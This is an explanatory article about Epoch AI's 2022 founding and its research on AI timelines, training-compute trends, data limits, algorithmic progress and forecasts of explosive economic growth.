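# Epoch's 2022 founding announcement and research agenda

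## The 2022 announcement and its research agenda

Epoch, now called Epoch AI, is a research organization that studies how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and why. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers founded the organization after the success of their 2022 paper on the computing power behind such models. Seven researchers announced Epoch in June 2022, aiming to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive.

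### Transformative AI and the demand for dates

Transformative AI (TAI) is loosely defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded Epoch from the start and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, gives this definition and lists examples that would probably qualify. They include AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, and AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also count if they became the main driver of the change. None of these examples requires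 a machine with a humanlike mind or all human skills, so TAI is a broader idea than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at virtually any intellectual task.

Readers tended to underestimate the scale of change meant by "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than they did from the Black Death or the two world wars.

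AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Many of them rest on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a measure of how fast hardware runs.)

A grantmaker's priorities can depend on when it expects TAI to arrive. Karnofsky put the probability of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that without this view Open Philanthropy would probably still have worked on the risks of advanced AI, but would not have ranked them so high. He had little to support the number. He thought expert surveys mostly collected off-the-cuff answers and that extrapolating trends gave "little to go on". He based his estimate largely on private conversations with a few researchers.

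A lot of money depended on such judgments. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), put Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the funding for AI safety. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, and a second report, by Tom Davidson, followed in 2021. Such judgments also matter to governments, because laws and regulators take years to set up. A policy-maker who expects TAI in ten years has reason to start on different things from one who expects it in eighty.

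### What the founders announced

On 27 June 2022, *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the organization on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. According to the forum's topic page *Epoch AI*, the announcement had appeared on Epoch's own website on 23 June. The seven founders were Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Marius Hobbhahn, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos. Their backgrounds included machine learning, statistics, economics, forecasting, physics and engineering. They planned to hire two to four more people that summer, at salaries from $60,000 to $80,000.

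The text on Epoch's own site has changed since 2022, so the forum copy is the safer guide to what the founders originally wrote. One later version, Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, has twelve staff profiles under the sentence about seven founders, including several for people outside the founding team. In an even later Epoch AI version, the forecasting work aims to predict "when and how" AI will be developed, while the forum copy has "when and how fast".

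The founders removed MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from the list of close collaborators in the EA Forum version of *Announcing Epoch*. They explained in a footnote that they worked with individual researchers at MIT but did not have permission to use its name to imply a partnership. One of those researchers, Neil Thompson, remained on the page as an adviser. The version on LessWrong, another discussion site, still lists MIT CSAIL as a close collaborator.

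The other adviser was Davidson, of Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and administered money for a project without its own legal charity. The money came from Open Philanthropy, whose *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022, under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. A general support grant leaves the recipient free to decide how to spend it.

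Sevilla and colleagues divided the research into two lines:

- **Trends in machine learning.** They would gather data on the previous two decades of the field, explain what had happened, and extrapolate it.
- **Quantitative forecasting models.** They would use methods from economics and statistics to predict when advanced AI would arrive and how fast.

The two lines of research were meant to support each other. The study of trends would supply numbers the forecasting model needed, such as the yearly growth in spending on training. Building the model would show which numbers most affected its forecasts, and so which trends deserved more study. The founders also said they might take up questions of AI governance "opportunistically", where they were well placed to help. They mentioned near-term advances in AI, and compute governance (regulating AI through control over computing power).

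They also wanted to build a field of AI forecasting, with shared data and tools. They could already point to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a study of the training compute of more than 100 models, and had released its dataset with an interactive chart. Our World in Data, *The Economist* and the OECD had already featured it. They had less forecasting work of their own to show. Earlier in June, Ho had published explanations of two existing models, from Open Philanthropy reports by Cotra and Davidson. Open Philanthropy had therefore provided Epoch's money, one of its advisers and the first forecasts it examined.

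### Biological anchors

Cotra's model estimates when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive by estimating the year in which an AI project could first afford enough compute to train a transformative model. Ho's explanation for Epoch AI splits this problem into how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could afford it.

Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and something must have "trained" it, whether one childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra worked out six such comparisons, called "anchors", and weighted each by how plausible it seemed.

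| Anchor | What it takes as the measure | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power and quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
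| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is the probability that all six estimates are far too low. For comparison, training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The "horizon" is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person would process in a second (three or four words, for a reader). The horizon is short if a task provides feedback after every sentence, but if feedback comes only after months of work, each lesson takes far more compute. Total training compute is the number of operations per subjective second multiplied by the number of subjective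 seconds of training. Plausible horizons ranged from one subjective second to a billion, and Cotra regarded this as the largest uncertainty in the report.

To estimate when training TAI would become affordable, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together with the anchors, these assumptions gave a probability of TAI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

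Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) traces the forecast's largest error to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, rather than to the anchors, which look like the weakest part. Cotra had admitted spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because narrow tasks with clear scores are easier to optimize. Epoch's later data instead showed efficiency at the frontier roughly tripling every year, while the forecast had assumed growth of about 30%. Combined with growth in compute itself, the gain was 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times the forecasters had expected.

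When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the predicted date of AGI moved from 2043 to about 2030. Alexander observed that this matches current opinion, though that doesn't make it right. The exercise is close to what the founders had in mind in 2022, when they wrote that trends should inform the parameters of forecasting models. Hobbhahn, one of the founders, saw part of the problem early. According to Alexander, he argued that algorithmic progress would outpace Cotra's assumption, and that the model was overconfident because it treated such quantities as single fixed values.

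### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned only how much time, labor and compute had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He chose 1956 because the Dartmouth conference founded the field that year. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

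The simplest approach is to treat each year as a trial that may succeed or fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never happened, gives the chance of success on the next trial after N failures as 1/(N + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But by the same rule, the people at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, even though hardly any technology arrives that quickly.

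Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" drawn from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He looked at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, at inventions that had transformed work and society, and at how long mathematicians had taken to settle notable conjectures. He favored a value between 1/1000 and 1/100 and took 1/300 as the center. In the simplest version of his model, the chance for the next year after N failures is then 1/(300 + N). Sixty-four years of failure lower it only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes to about 4%. (In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Ho gave 4% as the first-trial probability itself, which is a slip.)

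Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total work of AI researchers as a trial, and separately each 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials would occur before 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8% and 15%, respectively. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

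Davidson acknowledged that the model ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. Ho stressed how much the result depends on the choice of reference classes, which is a matter of judgment. The exercise establishes only that six decades without AGI are weak evidence that it is far off, and that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on a prior belief that AGI would take centuries.

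Ho's summaries give a probability of 47% for 2050 under Cotra's model and 11% under Davidson's. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from the evidence each model uses. Cotra assumed that enough compute would very probably suffice and asked when it would be affordable, while Davidson assumed almost nothing about how AI works. Better data on compute would make both forecasts more precise, but it could not show which assumption to start from.

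### Could publicity speed up AI?

Two days after the announcement, an EA Forum commenter named ofer wrote that forecasts of TAI could be very useful, but research that excites people about scaling up models could also do harm. *The Economist* had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale", though ofer did not claim that the article had done damage. Ofer asked how Epoch decided what to study and how to present it.

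Sevilla answered by describing the publication policy. Any staff member could object to a planned paper or post. The team would then discuss it and hold it back if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit. If they could not agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. The team shared some unpublished work privately with selected readers.

Sevilla also defended openness. He wrote that AI researchers should think more about harmful publication, but that in AI safety "the pendulum has swung too far". He argued that large companies already had enormous incentives to invest in scaling, so discussing it was unlikely to make them invest much more, while people working on safety would benefit from seeing the best available estimates. This is plausible for companies that already train large models. It is less clearly true of investors or governments that had not yet taken notice of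 scaling, which Sevilla did not discuss.

Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often objections had changed anything. Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions of particular pieces, none of which had led to a substantive change, but also at least three occasions when the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Most of the restraint therefore came before the formal procedure began, where outsiders could not see it. Sevilla at first downvoted the question, partly because an organization with secret projects might have to lie in reply, but then decided he was overthinking it and withdrew the vote.

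## What the records of past AI systems show about compute, data and algorithms

The first half of Epoch's agenda is the study of trends, which begins with estimates because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used to train a model. Epoch keeps a public database of notable models. It enters a model's training compute if the developer reports it, and otherwise estimates it from whatever else the developer has published.

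### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains two methods. The first is to count operations. A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, the computer must also work backward through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

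training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it had trained on about 300 billion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a real training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For GPT-3, Epoch cites a measurement of 25%. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilization, 10,000 of these chips would need about 12 days to match GPT-3's total training compute.

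Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current guide to the database, gives typical rates of 30% to 50% for large runs, so a wrong guess causes a limited error. Errors are larger when a developer publishes neither the model's size nor the hardware. Epoch may then estimate compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Its staff fit a curve of score against compute for models whose training compute they know, then use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's scores. The result depends on which models they use for comparison. A developer with better methods than its rivals needs less compute for the same score, so this technique would overestimate that developer's compute.

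Epoch labels its estimates by the width of their 90% confidence ranges. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

### Three eras, or two

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952, drawing partly on three other groups' collections. Systems counted as milestones if they were heavily cited, historically important or a clear advance on earlier results. The sample therefore covers successful and well-known systems, and provides little information about ordinary ones or expensive failures.

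| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time of training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The change around 2010 is well supported. Before then, compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Afterward it grew more than three times as fast. The result hardly changes if the second period begins in 2012 instead.

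The third era is doubtful. It begins with AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, and consists of a few very expensive systems from large companies. Sevilla and colleagues chose its members by intuition, then found a statistical rule to justify the choice. They put the jump in scale at 10 to 100 times in the abstract but 100 to 1,000 times in the conclusion. When they counted 19 systems as large-scale instead of 16, the upper end of the range for the doubling time rose from 17 months to nearly 26. When they looked only at record-setting systems, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" between large and regular systems.

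The distinction helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed so widely. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI used 15 systems and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Three years later Lyzhov added seven newer systems and found that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest model of 2017. With so few systems, one or two very large models at either end of the period can determine the estimated growth rate.

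In 2024 Epoch estimated that the training compute of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably broken from this trend by training GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the GPT series. OpenAI had instead used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

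### Running out of text

The formula for training compute includes the number of tokens, so a company that wants to keep scaling up needs more text as well as more chips. Villalobos, another of Epoch's founders, led its work on whether the supply of text would last. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues compared how fast training datasets and the stock of human-written text were growing. They forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

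In a 2024 revision, Epoch estimated the stock of public human-written text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and projected that the largest training sets would match it between 2026 and 2032. Two findings had pushed the date back. Carefully filtered web pages trained models as well as hand-picked collections did, so the narrow category of high-quality text no longer set the limit. Researchers had also found that a model could train on the same text several times before the benefit faded.

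The first deadline has passed and the revised range has begun, but progress has not visibly stopped. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, were still climbing "unabated". This does not prove either forecast wrong, because developers keep their training sets private and can partly replace human writing with text produced by models. Epoch has not settled the question either. In January 2026, it said in its 2025 impact report (Epoch AI, 2026) that it was seeking funding for a study of whether data scarcity would limit scaling.

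Better text can also make up for a shortage of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the oldest text to the newest improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. On this evidence, a count of the remaining tokens leaves out much of what developers can still gain from data.

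### Better methods or more compute

Models improved over the years because developers spent more compute and because they found better methods, and both happened at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two. They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data, and added the date:

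error = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. If *a* is greater than zero, a later model performs like a larger model from an earlier year, and if *b* is greater than zero, it performs like an earlier model trained on more data. Together, *a* and *b* measure algorithmic progress. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by this gain.

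Ho and colleagues fitted such formulas to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute had contributed even more to the improvement in performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which Epoch researchers wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, combined many benchmarks into one scale and estimated a faster gain, about six times a year. Stewart, Roodman and Emberson of Epoch found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen faster still, about 13-fold a year over the previous three years, but cheaper hardware and competition between sellers can also lower prices.

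In all such estimates, algorithmic progress is a residual, the improvement left over after researchers account for compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements directly by training small models with and without them. An 8-month halving time would compound to a gain of tens of thousands of times between 2012 and 2023, but at the smallest scale they found a total gain of about 7.9 times.

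Their explanation is that some methods improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This switch accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a 2022 correction, when developers learned to train smaller models on more data within the same compute budget. An average yearly rate would therefore hide a few large jumps separated by long periods of small refinements. Ho and colleagues had considered whether new methods changed how steeply performance rises with scale, and had judged the effect negligible.

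*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the difference into two formulas. The usual approach treats capability C as the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T:

C = A × T

In this case, better algorithms help equally at any scale. The paper accepts that Gundlach and colleagues have refuted this version, and gives an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and further improvements have no effect until compute increases. If the second formula is closer to the truth, some of the gain that Epoch credits to algorithms would not have happened if compute had not grown.

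The same paper offers a rival explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers kept making those runs larger. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for and found other improvements. Past data cannot settle this, because compute has grown throughout the period.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the size of the distortion depends on how people measure progress. Comparing today's methods with those of 2012 at today's scale exaggerates the yearly gain. Davidson guesses that AI companies get a fairer figure because they compare methods every few months, and scale changes little in that time. The companies have not published the data that would confirm this.

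Patel and Han's small-scale result has the same problem. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3, and their earliest recipe came after the Transformer. Their figure of 3.7 may therefore understate how much improvements to models matter at the frontier.

### Chips, buildings and budgets

In 2025 Epoch began to track computing power as well as individual models. Its impact report describes a database of large clusters of AI chips and another of frontier data centers, for which staff use satellite images and building permits to estimate power use, computing capacity and completion dates. A database of chip sales followed in January 2026. Epoch said it made this shift because construction gives early, concrete signs of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing and where it may hit limits. The shift is more useful because developers are secretive, and a company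 can withhold the length of a training run much more easily than it can hide a large data center.

Company accounts are another source of evidence on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year.

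In work that Stewart summarized, Jason Li of Epoch used chip totals to estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Epoch's economics team used trade records to look for chips that official figures miss. Over the 15 months from April 2024, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of servers leaving for China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

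Spending covers much more than the training runs in Epoch's model database, including experiments and serving customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much algorithmic progress comes from experiments, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. If so, compute and algorithms are less separate than the formulas imply, and a company can use extra chips to find better methods without making its next training run larger.

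### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also said that outsiders generally overestimated the models' training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that some of the models were well below that threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, the totals include post-training.

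In March 2025, Willison (2025) shared a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted. According to the note, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which the statement didn't name. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The models under the line would then include several versions of Opus 4 and perhaps Opus 5.0. Nesov also lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of Opus 4.

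McCandlish spoke of outside estimates in general, and no reply from Epoch had surfaced by the next day, so it is unclear whether Epoch's figures for Claude were among those that were too high. Epoch's methods give some reason to suspect they were. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. If he is right, any estimate that infers Claude's compute from benchmark scores will be too high. A three- or fourfold error would still fall within the tenfold range of a "likely" estimate. But when someone fits a trend to a database, errors in the same direction do not partly cancel out as random errors do.

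The growth trend in training compute has held up less well. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in early 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute had grown fourfold each year since then, frontier models would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that. The trend may still hold for the largest models, but smaller ones now advance capabilities too, and a forecaster who knew only training compute would have underrated these Claude models.

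Total computing power has hardly become less important. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. McCandlish called compute an important foundation of AI research, but warned regulators against looking only at the size of single training runs. This is a reason for Epoch to track companies' total computing capacity rather than rank models by their final training run.

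### When a trend breaks

A trend line fitted to past data can't show when the trend will end. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted the figures with two straight lines that met in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line through the nine months to November would have given a drop of less than 0.02, while the newer line gives nearly 0.12.

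The curve alone cannot show whether larger training runs, better data or new methods caused the break, and each would suggest a different future. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so progress on other kinds of text may have been slower or faster. Anthropic published its own curve in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. To learn which change produced which gain, researchers have to vary one thing at a time, as Gundlach's team did with small models, but only the companies have the chips to do this at the frontier.

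## Models of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do to the economy

Using trends in compute to predict when advanced AI will arrive requires an estimate of how much compute such a system would need. Cotra had based that estimate on biology. In February 2023, two Epoch researchers proposed a way to estimate it from language models instead. Epoch also modeled what would happen to the economy once AI could do most human work.

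### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. Turing's imitation game rests on the same assumption. Their method, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, uses it to estimate how much compute such a model would require.

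Barnett and Besiroglu used the scaling law DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. They treated the error that remains at any scale as the natural unpredictability of human writing, since even a perfect model could not always guess the next word. Any error above that level then measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing.

The next step converts the excess into a length of text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model would each be to write any given token. Every token shifts the judge's odds slightly, and on average the natural logarithm of the odds moves by the excess. This gives a simple approximation:

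tokens needed ≈ ln(required odds) / excess per token

Suppose the excess is 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The judge starts with even odds and wants to reach 100 to 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the judge needs about 460 tokens, or roughly 350 words.

Human judges miss most of this evidence, so the method multiplies the length of text needed by a "slowdown factor". Nobody had measured this factor, so Epoch polled its own staff and got a median of 53, with most of the probability between 10 and 290. At 53, a human judge would need about 24,000 tokens to tell the model's writing from a scientist's. That is more than four scientific papers, which Epoch put at 5,600 tokens each on average.

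A forecaster runs the calculation backward, from a task to the compute needed to automate it. Barnett and Besiroglu chose writing scientific papers as the task, because AI that automated science would probably be transformative. The length of a paper determines the largest tolerable excess loss, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach it. With DeepMind's constants, reaching an excess of 0.01 nats takes about 6 × 10³² FLOP, tens of millions of times more than the largest training run of the time. The forecaster then uses trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford the equivalent of that much compute.

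Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* carries out this last step. It starts from a $61 million training run in 2023 and lets spending grow toward a cap, probably between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. Its published results give a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch added that these figures were not the authors' all-things-considered views. In his blog account, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI, but he hoped it would still be a better foundation than existing models.

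### An upper bound and its weak points

Barnett and Besiroglu regard the compute requirement as an upper bound because competence doesn't require imitation, just as a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. Developers may also find ways to produce good reasoning that take less compute than copying human text. Epoch therefore moved its estimated requirements down toward 10²⁵ FLOP before calculating dates. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed a draft, described the output in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, and recommended publication.

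Sempere also pointed out that the formula assumes evidence builds up steadily. A model might instead write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake, as image generators did with hands. A judge would then learn little until one of those mistakes appeared and settled the question.

Readers on LessWrong questioned the use of human text as the target in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. One commenter argued that a model's error on random internet pages is a poor guide to its error on scientific papers, and that an important new paper differs from all earlier ones by definition. Another noted that most science requires observing the world. Barnett largely agreed, and replied that he was trying to predict when models could think reliably over long stretches, and that large economic effects might not follow at once. The published table, however, gives dates for TAI itself.

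The result also depends heavily on guesses. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* recorded a median of 2033 from the interactive model in 2024, then varied the two least certain inputs:

| Assumption | Median year for TAI |
|---|---|
| Default: slowdown factor of about 7 to 433 | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Model must pass for human over ten times as much text | 2057 |
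| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |

A model needs more training to fool better judges, which makes the predicted date later. The scaling law is also uncertain. In April 2024 Epoch tried to replicate DeepMind's fit and found that the fit did not match DeepMind's own data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into a separate Epoch notebook for the same method, the median moved from 2054 to 2044 and the compute requirement fell about a hundredfold.

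Even a correct scaling law would have to hold far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. With DeepMind's constants, the worked case above would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ training tokens. That is more than 800 times Epoch's later estimate of all public human-written text, so nobody could carry out the training run as described.

Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, which can make a model excellent at mathematics without making it write more like a mathematician. The upper bound still holds, but this makes it a poor guide to when advanced AI will actually arrive.

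### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether economic growth could become about ten times faster if AI able to replace most workers arrives. They defined growth as explosive if world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%.

Their case rests on the fact that a society can reinvest its output in more factories and chips but can't quickly produce more adults. If chips can do people's work, investment can expand the labor force too. More workers then produce more output, which pays for more workers.

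Erdil and Besiroglu gave three versions of the argument. In the first, AI also does research, so that technology improves as the workforce expands:

output = technology × capital^β

Capital here includes the AI workers. Good ideas become harder to find over time, and the paper uses US data to set the returns to research at 0.32. Growth keeps accelerating if β and this value add up to more than 1, so β has to exceed 0.68. This condition is fairly easy to meet, since doubling all machines and AI workers would only have to raise output by about 60%.

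The second version assumes no new technology at all. Growth then passes 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough:

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 2023 chip prices, enough computing power to do one person's work would then cost $15,000, and the economy would have to save and invest about 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. The conclusion therefore depends on an estimate that is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, although falling chip prices would lower the cost over time.

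In the third version, humans always do some of the work. If AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and people move to the remaining 10%, output still rises a hundredfold under a moderate assumption about how much tasks depend on one another. This one-time increase produces explosive growth only if it happens within a decade or two.

### Bottlenecks, regulation and slow investment

Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections and judged each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They accepted that scarce land and energy must eventually stop growth, but estimated that the economy could first expand at least a hundredfold, which would take about 17 years at 30% a year. In response to the objection that investment would be too slow, they noted that China had sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%. An AI-driven economy would have to double that peak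 to reach 30%, but AI would help build the new capital.

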